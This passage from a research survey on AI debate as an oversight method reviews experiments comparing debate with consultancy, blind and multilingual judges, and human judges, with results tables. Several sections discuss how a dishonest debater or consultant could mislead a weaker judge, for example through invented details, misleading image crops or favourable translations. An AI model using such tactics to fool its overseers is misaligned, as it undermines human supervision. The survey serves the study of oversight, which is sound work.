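| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, an image counts as a win only if the honest debater beats all nine possible lies, so giving the judge only two digits to compare does not inflate the result.

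The liar can choose which pixels to show, but every pixel it shows is part of the true digit. Suppose the digit is a 7 and the liar says it is a 1. The liar can reveal points along the stem, which would fit either digit. The honest debater then reveals the far end of the top bar, where a 1 has no pixels. Naming the digit in advance matters because otherwise the liar wins if the judge favours any wrong digit, and it can switch to whichever one the revealed pixels resemble.

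The lies that still fooled the judge were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An 8 covers most of the places where a 5 has white pixels, so few of a 5's white pixels are evidence against an 8. A black pixel where an 8 would be white would disprove the claim, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only white pixels.

### Was it the opponent that helped?

Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels, so a single agent choosing the pixels might have helped the judge just as much. A 2026 version of the experiment tested this by adding consultancy, in which one agent picks all the evidence. It used digits, clothing, and photographs of animals and vehicles, each in an original and a statistically altered version. The experimenters divided every image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them.

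There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, and some of them make a wrong answer look right. The experimenters used quantilization to control how thoroughly the agents exploited this. A quantilizer ranks its options from best to worst and picks at random from a top portion of the list. It optimises more strongly as that portion gets smaller, and does not optimise at all if it picks from the whole list.

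With a judge trained only on random cells, stronger consultants gave worse answers on all six sets of images. Accuracy fell by 3 points on the ordinary digits and by as much as 23 on the altered ones. In debate, accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its starting level, so at full strength debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than consultancy.

However, debate never beat the weakest consultant by more than 3 points, even though that consultant only named the answer that the judge would favour on average over all possible sets of cells. The opponent seems to have protected the judge from misleading evidence without making the judge much better informed.

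The experimenters then trained judges on the consultancies and debates themselves, using the true answers. When the judge could also see which digit each agent had named, its accuracy on ordinary digits was 94.4% with consultancy and between 88.3% and 94.1% with different versions of debate. No version was clearly better than consultancy. But a developer can train a judge this way only on questions with known answers. On the questions that oversight is meant for, the judge probably has weaknesses that training hasn't removed, and an opponent may help there even if it only stops a consultant from exploiting them.

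The 2018 proposal lets both debaters name the same digit. In experiments, they often did, and then neither gained anything by revealing informative cells. A judge that saw only the cells was right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than with random cells. The experimenters suggest that the second debater name its answer only after all the cells are visible.

None of these agents could explain what a cell showed. Letting them attach a one-bit signal to each cell made no difference to accuracy. Real arguments might help more, particularly when a judge has the evidence but cannot interpret it.

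### A judge that reads descriptions

Irving and colleagues warned that debate needs evidence that cannot be a lie. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. The blind judge in Adhikari and Lapata's experiment is in a similar position, because it never sees any part of the image.

The debaters were four vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input and have about 7 billion parameters each. The questions came from three datasets. MME has yes-or-no questions, mostly about what a picture shows, MathVista has mathematical questions about diagrams and charts, and MMMU has college-level questions from many subjects. The debates were belief-consistent. Depending on the pair, the models disagreed on roughly a quarter to a third of the MME questions and more than half of the MMMU questions.

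Each model described the image, then argued for its own answer over two rounds, and the judge scored the premises as in the conference timetable example. Consultants also defended their own answers. The table gives average accuracy on the disputed questions and how many points debate improved on the model alone.

| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 5.5 |
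| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 13.4 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 21.0 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 28.6 |

Much of Molmo-O's gain of almost 29 points could come from the judge being given a better answer, because Molmo-O was the weakest of the four models and its opponents were right more often. Qwen2.5-VL is a more useful comparison, because a developer who knew it was the best model could simply have trusted it. Debate improved on Qwen2.5-VL by 5.5 points and on consultancy by only 0.6 points.

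These are also averages over many pairings, and debate did not help in some of them. Adhikari and Lapata report that both debate and consultancy made the answers worse when one model was much better than the other, as when Qwen2.5-VL faced Molmo-O on MME.

### Weaker, or only blind?

Adhikari and Lapata first presented these results as weaker models supervising stronger ones. The judge cannot see the images, but it has 32 billion parameters, more than four times as many as any debater, and it learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The abstract of the published version, *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2025), more accurately describes "blind" models supervising "sighted" ones.

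A judge like this can sometimes answer without the picture or the debaters. One MMMU question asks how many molecules of the sweetener saccharin one can make from 30 carbon atoms, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen. A judge that remembers the formula, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work out that there is only enough carbon and oxygen for four molecules. On multiple-choice questions, the judge could even choose an answer that neither debater had given.

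The consultancy results give a rough idea of how much the judge contributes. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 42% for the models alone, 53% with consultancy and 59% with debate, so about two-thirds of the improvement appears without an opponent. That part must come from the judge's knowledge and reasoning, from its questions, or from contradictions it noticed between a consultant's argument and description. Adhikari and Lapata also found that debate added a lot on MMMU, where the questions require the most knowledge and reasoning, as one would expect if the judge were supplying some of both.

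The experiment can't separate these contributions any further because Adhikari and Lapata don't report how well the judge does with only the question, or with the question and the two descriptions but no arguments. Either comparison would be easy to run. A blind judge with 7 billion parameters or fewer would be a better test of whether a weak supervisor can judge answers with the help of debate.

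Even so, debate let the judge resolve many disputes about pictures it had never seen. The judge can't work out which way a particular graph slopes by reasoning alone, so on such questions the debaters must have supplied useful information. The results support combining a model that sees with a model that reasons, but they provide little evidence about supervising a model that does both better than its judge.

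### "Deceptive" consultants

Adhikari and Lapata also compared how often each model persuaded the judge with how often it was right. They call a model "deceptive" if it wins more often than it is right. Every model was defending its own answer, so the word does not imply an intention to mislead. In consultancy, three of the four models were deceptive in this sense (all but Qwen2.5-VL). In debate, most models' win rates were close to their accuracy.

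This counts in favour of debate, although some of the difference is arithmetic. On a disputed yes-or-no question, exactly one debater is right and exactly one wins. Their average win rate is therefore 50%, the same as their average accuracy, however badly the judge chooses, so they can't both win more often than they are right. Two consultants questioned separately can, because the judge may believe one when it says yes and the other when it says no.

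A model's win rate can also match its accuracy even if it doesn't win the debates in which it is right. A model that is right half the time and wins half the time might win every debate in which it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is the better measure, and it averages about six points higher with debate than with consultancy.

### Training the models on the verdicts

If a blind judge's verdicts are good enough, they could be used to train vision-language models. Adhikari and Lapata had the judge model turn each verdict into a short explanation, written as if the judge could see the image. They then trained vision-language models to produce these explanations, with no human labelling of any of the data. Where possible, they trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third.

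In the first version of the study, training on debates raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an older model that had not taken part in them, from 45.3% to 52.1%, and that of LLaVA-OneVision from 63.2% to 67.5%. Training on consultancies instead lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 43.4% and raised LLaVA-OneVision's to 65.0%.

The published version reports new training runs with two more models. It also weights the average by the number of questions, so MME counts for almost two-thirds of the total.

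| Model | Before training | Trained on consultancies | Trained on debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0% | 50.4% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4% | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0% | 75.2% | 77.2% |

All four models improved after training on debates. After training on consultancies, LLaVA-1.5 got worse and Qwen2.5-VL improved about half as much, but LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL improved nearly as much. Those two may have mainly learned how to explain their reasoning step by step from a larger model that does it well. Training the models on explanations that the same judge wrote without a debate would have tested this. Qwen2-VL also fell from 56.7% to 53.0% on MathVista, so the improvement was not uniform.

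The method also produces worrying training data. The judge picks the right answer to only about 59% of the disputed questions, and Adhikari and Lapata do not describe removing the wrong verdicts. The data therefore contains confident descriptions of things that may not be in the picture, written by a model that had no access to the image.

### Details that nobody can check

A blind judge has no equivalent of the quotation check for a claim such as "the blue umbrella is directly below the black one". In the sample judgement about grey cars and minivans, one debater's general description of the image mentions only clouds and sky, while the other's mentions a tandem bicycle, several SUVs and a motorcycle. At least one debater seems to have badly misdescribed the picture. The judge favoured the longer description because it was consistent with that debater's argument, but a careful, dishonest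 debater could also have kept the two consistent.

In *WISE*, a related system (Cherian, Lohit and Peng, 2026), several models work towards a consensus on visual problems, with some text-only models reviewing the solutions. In one problem, someone cuts across a folded ribbon and the models must work out how many pieces result. One solver counts 12 cuts and answers 13 pieces. Another counts 11 cuts and answers 11 pieces. A text-only reader can object that 11 cuts should make 12 pieces, but can't count the cuts.

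In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested a remedy in a game for human players. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. They can say anything and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the picture, but each may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. Alice says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, says it's a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above and below the rectangle, and Bob needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single point, and Alice reveals it.

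The judge rarely needs to see a pixel, because the possibility of revealing one is enough to discourage lies. If Alice misstates a colour, Bob can reveal his one pixel to prove it, and if he doesn't, the judge can assume she is right. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games, but ran no formal experiment. Disputes about colour are also unusually easy to settle with one pixel, whereas a dispute about whether a face looks frightened may never be reducible to a single pixel.

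Vision-language models could make similar moves. The two Molmo models can already point to a location in an image. A blind judge could use two such points to check whether one umbrella is lower than the other, but would have to trust that there are umbrellas at those points. A crop (a small piece of the image) is stronger evidence because software can verify where it came from. But the judge would need some ability to see, and a debater could still choose a misleading crop, just as the liar could choose misleading pixels. The opponent could respond by revealing the area next to it. Adhikari and Lapata did not test partial visual access but suggest it as future work.

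A judge that can see the image may still misjudge answers about it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues found in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) that models often pay little attention to the image when they compare two answers, and prefer the more informative one. In one example, the judge chose an answer that named a park, although when asked directly it recognised that nothing in the picture indicated the name. A debater could exploit this by adding invented details. *Seeing Isn't Believing* reports that models used as judges often miss errors in how objects are arranged, and do only slightly better when they compare two outputs.

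A crop may also have less influence on an answer than it appears to. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) proposes a test for this. Valid evidence should make a model favour the answer it supports, and if the experimenter changes which answer the evidence supports, the model's preference should change to match. The paper finds that a model's accuracy does not always match its use of the evidence in this sense. Anyone testing debate with crops would therefore need to measure accuracy and also check whether swapping or removing the crops changes the verdict.

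### Video, sound and medical images

The closest thing to a test of debate on video is *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which a prosecution and a defence argued over whether YouTube videos were scams. Software checked that every quotation came from the video's text and that every cited frame existed. However, the judge was built on the same model as the debaters and saw the same frames and text, so it was not weaker than they were.

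Debate without special training did not help this judge. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 80.9% with one small model and from 83.8% to 79.2% with another. With six larger models, the change ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 2.2.

An opponent did help against misleading arguments, though. Wang and colleagues showed judges an argument for the wrong verdict that cited only genuine evidence. One small model, GLM-4.1V, abandoned 57.6% of its correct verdicts after reading that argument alone, but only 10.5% after reading both sides and their rebuttals. Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned fewer than 1% either way. A reply from the other side can therefore protect an easily misled judge from a false account of what a frame means, while checking that the frame exists does not.

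In *Dialectic-Med*, Lu and Su (2026) gave the opponent a tool for finding parts of an image that count against the first model's diagnosis. If the first model says pneumonia, for example, the opponent might look for areas of clear lung. On questions about chest X-rays, the full system scored 72.46%. It scored 67.02% without an opponent and 63.15% with an opponent that argued in words without the tool. Objections that did not point to anything in the image apparently lowered the score. Lu and Su aimed to make diagnosis more accurate, and they describe no judge weaker than the other models.

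As of late 2026, there appears to be no published debate experiment on video, audio or medical images in which the judge is weaker than the debaters. Evidence for still images is also limited. The pixel experiments used tiny pictures and no arguments. Adhikari and Lapata's judge could not see the images but was otherwise more capable than the debaters, and Kenton and colleagues used the same model as judge and debaters in their image debates.

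## Does debate work in languages other than English?

Nearly all the debates described so far were in English. *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026) extends the method to other languages, with a judge weaker than the debaters, and reports good results. Each debater argues for the answer it believes, as in Adhikari and Lapata's debates about images, and a blind judge picks the winner.

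Ranaldi and Ranaldi have the judge decide by dialectic argumentation, a structured way of weighing arguments against each other, because an ordinary debate provides little verifiable evidence for the verdict. On six tasks, covering multilingual questions and questions with images, their method consistently did better than baselines with a single expert model. They also trained the debaters on the weaker judge's written judgements, and report that this improved the debaters' reasoning without labelled answers.

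Single-model baselines are easy to beat, because a weak model gains whenever the judge picks a better opponent's answer, as in Adhikari and Lapata's debates. Jiang and colleagues found that belief-consistent debate can also fail with weak judges. Debate can do badly in one language even when its average result over several languages is good.

If a debate in Swahili ends in the wrong verdict, the debaters may have argued badly in Swahili, or the judge may have weighed Swahili arguments badly. Most of the evidence concerns the second possibility, in which case translating the transcript into English before the verdict might help.

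### Dialectic argumentation, step by step

The procedure comes from earlier work by overlapping groups of researchers. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Dialectic-RAG, developed for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents related to a question and a model uses them to answer. The documents may be in several languages and contradict one another.

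Suppose someone asks in English when a certain bridge on the border between Spain and Portugal opened. A Portuguese article says that builders finished it in 1886, a Spanish one says that traffic first crossed it in 1888, and a third article describes a different bridge. The model then works through four steps:

1. **Extraction:** it picks out the passages that might answer the question, here the ones with dates.
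2. **Explanation:** it cites each passage and argues whether it is relevant. The third article drops out because it concerns another bridge.
3. **Dialectic argumentation:** it compares the remaining arguments from a neutral point of view and combines them into one explanation. The two dates don't conflict, because one refers to the building work and the other to the traffic.
4. **Answer:** it gives a short answer in the language of the question, which is 1888.

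In a debate, the two debaters' arguments replace the documents. Unlike the argument graphs described earlier, the procedure has no calculation that someone could rerun to check the verdict.

Ranaldi and colleagues tested Dialectic-RAG on three sets of questions covering 11 languages in total, with five Wikipedia passages per question. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are for small models the researchers trained on worked examples.

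| Model | No documents | Documents | Documents and four steps | Trained on ordinary examples | Trained on four-step examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 57.4 | 64.8 | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 40.4 | 55.3 | 62.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.6 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 1B | 31.2 | 46.9 | 45.0 | 47.8 | 51.9 |

The four steps raised the two large models' scores by about seven points. Removing the second or third step lowered their scores by about 5% and 6.5% on one set of questions, so the weighing itself seems to matter. But the two small models did slightly worse with the steps, and Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that these models could not produce the reasoning required. This is a concern for oversight because the judge there is by definition the weaker model.

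Training solved the problem, but the method can't be used directly for oversight. The training examples came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and the researchers kept only those that ended in the known correct answer, discarding more than half. A supervisor without reference answers could not filter the examples this way. The 2026 study also reverses the direction of teaching, with a weaker judge teaching stronger debaters.

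Ranaldi and colleagues tested the method on contradictory sources, using questions about territories that more than one country claims, asked in English and two other languages. GPT-4o's agreement score rose from 66.6% without documents to 81.6% with them and 100% with the four steps. However, these percentages are consistent with a set of only 20 questions, and a model can give the same wrong answer in every language.

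### An auditor for flattery

*Advancing Oversight Reasoning across Languages for Audit Sycophantic Behaviour via X-Agent* (Pucci and Ranaldi, 2025) applies similar reasoning to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In the paper's opening example, a user writing in Chinese claims to be a sports expert and says China was the strongest country at a certain Olympic Games. The user then asks which country won the most medals, and the model answers China.

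The X-Agent system questions the model about its answer for three rounds. The model's replies must not contradict themselves, and their premises must support the claim and together be enough to establish it. The model also may not use the user's opinion as a reason. X-Agent then reviews the exchange, identifies where the model deferred to the user, and writes a corrected answer with an explanation. In one mode, it can search for evidence first.

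Pucci and Ranaldi report that X-Agent reduced unwarranted agreement across tasks and languages, and that its explanations were useful for training. X-Agent's setup is closer to consultancy than to debate, because one model answers questions and no opponent replies. The auditor, Qwen3-32B, was also larger than every model it audited except GPT-4o. The other four had about 8 billion parameters each.

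The test cases include only questions on which the model changed its answer to match the user's view, so deleting the user's opinion and asking again would restore the original answer every time, without an auditor. That original answer may be wrong too, so X-Agent's accuracy is a better measure of its value than how often it stops the model from agreeing with the user.

### Does the verdict change with the language?

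Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judge models the same material in different languages. The material covered 25 languages in total and five tasks: answering questions about a text, mathematics, translation, summarising and dialogue. The judge had to say whether an answer was correct or, in a second version, grade it from 1 to 5. Every answer was the reference answer, so a perfect judge would always say "correct".

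They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often several raters agree with how often they would agree by chance. Here, each language counts as a rater. If *P* is the share of pairs of verdicts that match and *P*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, then:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fu and Liu report an average of about 0.3, but averaging all their published results gives 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Agreement with the English verdict was generally higher for European languages such as Spanish and German, and lower for languages with little training data. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for many languages, was no more consistent than the others.

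These figures sound worse than they are, because when nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa can be low even if the verdicts usually match. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to questions about a text. At that rate, two unrelated verdicts would match 95.4% of the time, so verdicts that match 96.1% of the time get a kappa of only 0.14. The last column below, calculated from the published accuracy and kappa, shows how often the verdicts in two languages match.

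| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a text | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

The first two judges have almost the same kappa, but one is very consistent and the other is barely more consistent than a coin toss. The third has the highest kappa in the study, yet it changes its verdict between languages about a fifth of the time. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) found the same distortion in their data in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*. Fu and Liu's finding of inconsistency holds for some judges and tasks, but the average of 0.3 summarizes it poorly. The test also can't show whether judges accept wrong answers more readily in some languages, a weakness that a dishonest debater could exploit.

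Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, ran a test that is closer to a debate. The judge sees an instruction and two responses, one of which follows the instruction better by an objective standard. GPT-4.1 Mini translated all 419 items into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, under instructions to preserve every error. Four models judged each version with the responses in both orders. A verdict of a tie counted as half correct.

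| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, mixed | Verdict changes from English to Chinese | Verdict changes when the order is swapped (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 9.3% |

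Across all the judges, switching to Chinese or mixed text changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts. Translating an item into Chinese changes the verdict about as often as swapping the order of the two responses in English does (last two columns), so many of these changes probably come from items on which the judge's verdict was already unstable.

But wavering alone would not lower accuracy this consistently. All four judges did best in English, by margins too large to be chance. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the figures imply that about 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese and only 4% from wrong to right.

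When Yin showed the judges a good English response alongside its Chinese translation, they called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so they didn't simply prefer English text. Yin's reading of some of the disagreements suggests that judges sometimes rewarded a fluent translation and overlooked a requirement in the instruction, which could help a debater with a wrong answer.

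The judges were also more sensitive to the order of the responses when the text mixed English and Chinese. On average, swapping the responses changed 12.1% of verdicts in English, 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% in mixed text. Technical debates outside English would often be mixed, because speakers keep English names for software or quote English sources. The judge should therefore read such debates in both orders.

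### Images and smaller judges

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) extended these tests to judges that take images as input. They tested 22 models on their MM-JudgeBench, which contains over 60,000 pairs of answers in 25 languages. In one example, the picture shows a dog on a leash next to a bench. One answer describes this correctly, and the other adds a nonexistent inscription on the bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the correct answer in English, but in French it chose the other one and praised it for "correctly" identifying the inscription.

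On the part of the benchmark with known correct preferences, GPT-5 was almost equally accurate in English (81.7%) and Kazakh (80.6%), a language with far less training data. Several weaker judges lost much more:

| Judge | English | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65.3% | 58.3% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.2% | 40.1% |

A judge that guesses would score 50%, so InternVL did modestly better than guessing in English and almost no better than guessing in Kazakh. Gemma's score is below 50% partly because the researchers counted a verdict as wrong if their software could not read it. Laskar and colleagues conclude that a model's size does not reliably predict how stable its performance is across languages. One of the smallest models, for example, scored 54% in both English and Kazakh, though that is barely better than guessing.

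The strongest judge's stability offers limited reassurance about oversight, because the judge in a debate is supposed to be weaker than the debaters. A developer could use the strongest available multilingual model as the judge today. But once the debaters are stronger than any available judge, the judge's weakness in Kazakh widens the gap between them.

Training reduced the problem for at least one small judge. After Laskar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on translated examples with known preferences, its accuracy was 14 points higher than with simple prompting. Fu and Liu found that combining several judges made verdicts more consistent.

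Researchers rarely check how well model judges perform in languages other than English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed an archive of language-technology research. Of 650 papers that mention model judges, only 33 covered multilingual settings or languages with little data. The survey found that many of those 33 relied on a single judge and trusted it too readily.

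### Do the debates themselves differ?

A judge can only weigh the arguments it gets, and debaters may argue differently in different languages. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) tested whether they do, using 426 debates on 71 motions in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. Four leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, took the four roles in each debate. Each model kept the same role for a given motion in all six languages.

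Another model broke every speech into claims. Software then used three measures to score how similar each claim was to the closest earlier claim in the same debate. Only the Chinese debates returned to earlier claims more than the English ones on all three measures. The other four languages scored higher or lower than English depending on the measure.

Much of the Chinese difference may come from how software represents Chinese text. When Lai translated Chinese debates into English and measured them again, the gap on the main measure fell from 0.047 to 0.009, or to 0.014 when compared with English debates that had also been through a round of translation. The score also only weakly matched people's judgements of individual pairs of claims. With a correction based on those judgements, Lai estimates that about five percentage points more of the claims in Chinese debates were real repetitions.

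Debates with more repetition tended to get lower marks for quality from a separate model, though some repetition is necessary because a good rebuttal has to return to the claim it answers. Asking the debaters to add something new in every speech reduced repetition in all six languages, but the gap between Chinese and English remained. The instruction clearly improved the quality of the final arguments only in English, so instructions that help English debaters may need separate testing in other languages.

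None of these debates had a correct answer, so the study can't show whether the truthful side argues less well in Chinese. Lai also chose six languages with plenty of training data, to avoid measuring simple incompetence, which leaves out languages such as Swahili, where incompetence is the worry.

*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) covered Swahili, Nigerian Pidgin and five larger languages. Its dataset, DebateBias-8K, has 8,400 prompts about women's rights, religion, terrorism and economic "backwardness". For each prompt, one model must write both sides of a debate and choose which of five groups, such as Arabs or Africans, the "modern" expert comes from and which the "stereotyped" expert comes from.

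The group that a model gave the stereotyped role depended on the language. In debates about backwardness, GPT-4o gave Africans that role 58.4% of the time in English and 77.3% in Nigerian Pidgin. In debates about religion, Llama 3 gave it to Arabs 94.8% of the time in English and to Indians 62.1% of the time in Hindi. Since the order of the groups was random, a model with no preference would have chosen each group about a fifth of the time.

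The prompts ask for a "stereotyped" expert, so some of these choices may reflect a model's knowledge of common stereotypes more than its own views. Saeed and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with neutral labels. The experiment also had no judge, and the models did not argue against each other. Still, the results suggest that if a judge shares these associations, a debater could make a false claim about a group more believable by arguing in a language where the stereotype is strong, and an opponent built on the same model might not object.

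### Should the judge read a translation?

Translating everything into English may not help, even if judges are best in English. In the only direct comparison so far, Mehrabi and colleagues tested four judges with different kinds of instructions on material in 27 languages. In the part that used human ratings of translations involving African languages, all four judges agreed less with the human ratings when they first translated the text into English than when they read the original with English instructions. For Gemma 3, for example, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.33.

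However, this result is weak evidence about debates, because the task was to rate translations. Translating a clumsy Yoruba sentence into English can remove the faults that the judge is supposed to notice. In a debate, the judge has to assess whether a claim is true and whether an objection answers it, and a decent translation should preserve both the claim and the objection.

Translating the instructions instead had opposite effects on different judges. On reference texts that deserved high marks, it raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's score fell by more than two points. No single set of instructions will suit every judge, so a developer would have to test each judge in each language.

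Translation quality strongly affects the results. Laskar and colleagues translated their main image test with three models of different quality. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 68.8% of the time on average with the best translator, and 64.4% and 58.1% with the other two, with the same judge and original questions. Translation errors may therefore explain some of the drop that Yin measured in Chinese, especially as no bilingual person checked the full set of translations. Excluding 19 items that software flagged as suspicious made little difference to how often verdicts changed, but such software can't detect changes in meaning.

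A debate would be particularly sensitive to such damage, because one word can decide it. In the bile duct debate, the verdict depended on the difference between "part of" and "same as". Quotations are also a problem. Software can match a quotation with the original text but not with a free translation of it, so the judge would have to trust the translator as well as the debaters.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

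Of the studies in this section, only Ranaldi and Ranaldi's has a weaker judge decide multilingual debates. It compares the debaters and judge together with single models, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the result. The studies of judges by Fu and Liu, Yin, Laskar and colleagues, and Mehrabi and colleagues involve no debates. Lai's debates have no judge who must find the truth. Nobody has tested whether translating a debate helps a weaker judge.

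One experiment could address all of this. It needs questions with known answers and the same passages in every language. Belebele, a reading-comprehension dataset in 122 language variants that Mehrabi and colleagues use, would do. Two copies of a strong model would see the passage and debate each question, once in English and once in, say, Swahili. A weaker judge without the passage would then read each debate both in the original and in translation:

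| Debaters argue in | Judge reads | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | – |
| English | Swahili translation | Can the judge weigh arguments in Swahili? |
| Swahili | Swahili original | Do the debaters argue as well in Swahili? |
| Swahili | English translation | Does translating the debate help the judge? |

Translation errors would make the first two comparisons harder to interpret. To measure these errors, the experimenters could translate some English debates into Swahili and back, as Lai did with Chinese, and have Swahili speakers check a sample. Parallel passages would also solve the problem with quotations, because software could replace each verified quotation with the matching sentence from the passage in the other language.

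The judge should also answer in each language both without any arguments and after hearing a single consultant. A judge might be ten points less accurate in Swahili than in English but gain just as much from debate. The gap in accuracy would then be a weakness of the judge, and debate would still be worth using.

The experiment would need around 440 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, if changing the language alters about 14% of verdicts, as it did for GPT-4.1 Mini. Belebele has up to 900 questions per language. A second version, using mathematics problems that the judge can see, would test debate when the debaters are more capable than the judge. Translation might matter more there because the judge has to follow the reasoning as well as compare quotations.

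If debates turn out to work best in English, a developer who uses a model as the judge could translate Swahili questions and hold the debates in English. A human judge who reads only Swahili would still need the arguments in Swahili, so the experiment should also include some human judges.

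## Do people judge better after a debate?

People judge debates about a science-fiction story they haven't read more accurately than they would by guessing, but they have no prior opinions about the story. On most important questions, judges already hold beliefs that may be wrong. Two experiments have measured whether people with prior beliefs move towards the truth after a debate, and a third has tested how easily a debater can sway them by other means.

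### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They chose 68 judges from 650 people they surveyed in the United States. Half held mainstream views, and the rest were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

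Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Then, over three rounds, either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides (a debate) or a single copy defended a randomly chosen side (a consultancy). Judges could ask questions between rounds. The models could cite web pages, some of them misinformation, but the judges could not open the pages. The judge then gave a second verdict. The table shows accuracy over 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

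| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues describe the benefit as much larger for mainstream judges (15 points, against 5 for sceptics), but those figures are the differences in accuracy between debate and consultancy. The mainstream figure is larger mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. For sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2).

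Debate's clearest advantage was that fewer judges gave up a correct answer. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. A lone consultant often swayed the judge, whichever side it took. In the 140 consultancies where the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time. In the 83 where the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge switched to the right answer 75% of the time.

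Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

The comparison with consultancy is flawed because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This matters less for the seven-point gain, which compares each verdict with the same judge's earlier one. But because only 51 people judged the 448 debates, the results carry less information than they would if each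 debate had a different judge.

The study also includes 184 claims about climate change, but only models judged those. The models' accuracy fell sharply when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, and it was steadier with debate. About four-fifths of the claims were true, so a judge could have scored about 80% by always answering "true". On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o's accuracy after debates was 78.5% when told to judge as a particular participant, with that person's background and beliefs, and 69.8% without those instructions. That comparison covers only verdicts after the debate, so it doesn't show how much the arguments improved accuracy in either case.

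### Unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study of 507 people and ten topics on which most people have only weak opinions, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), exascale computing and supersonic aircraft. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had the advantage of knowing more than the judges, but they had no hidden text.

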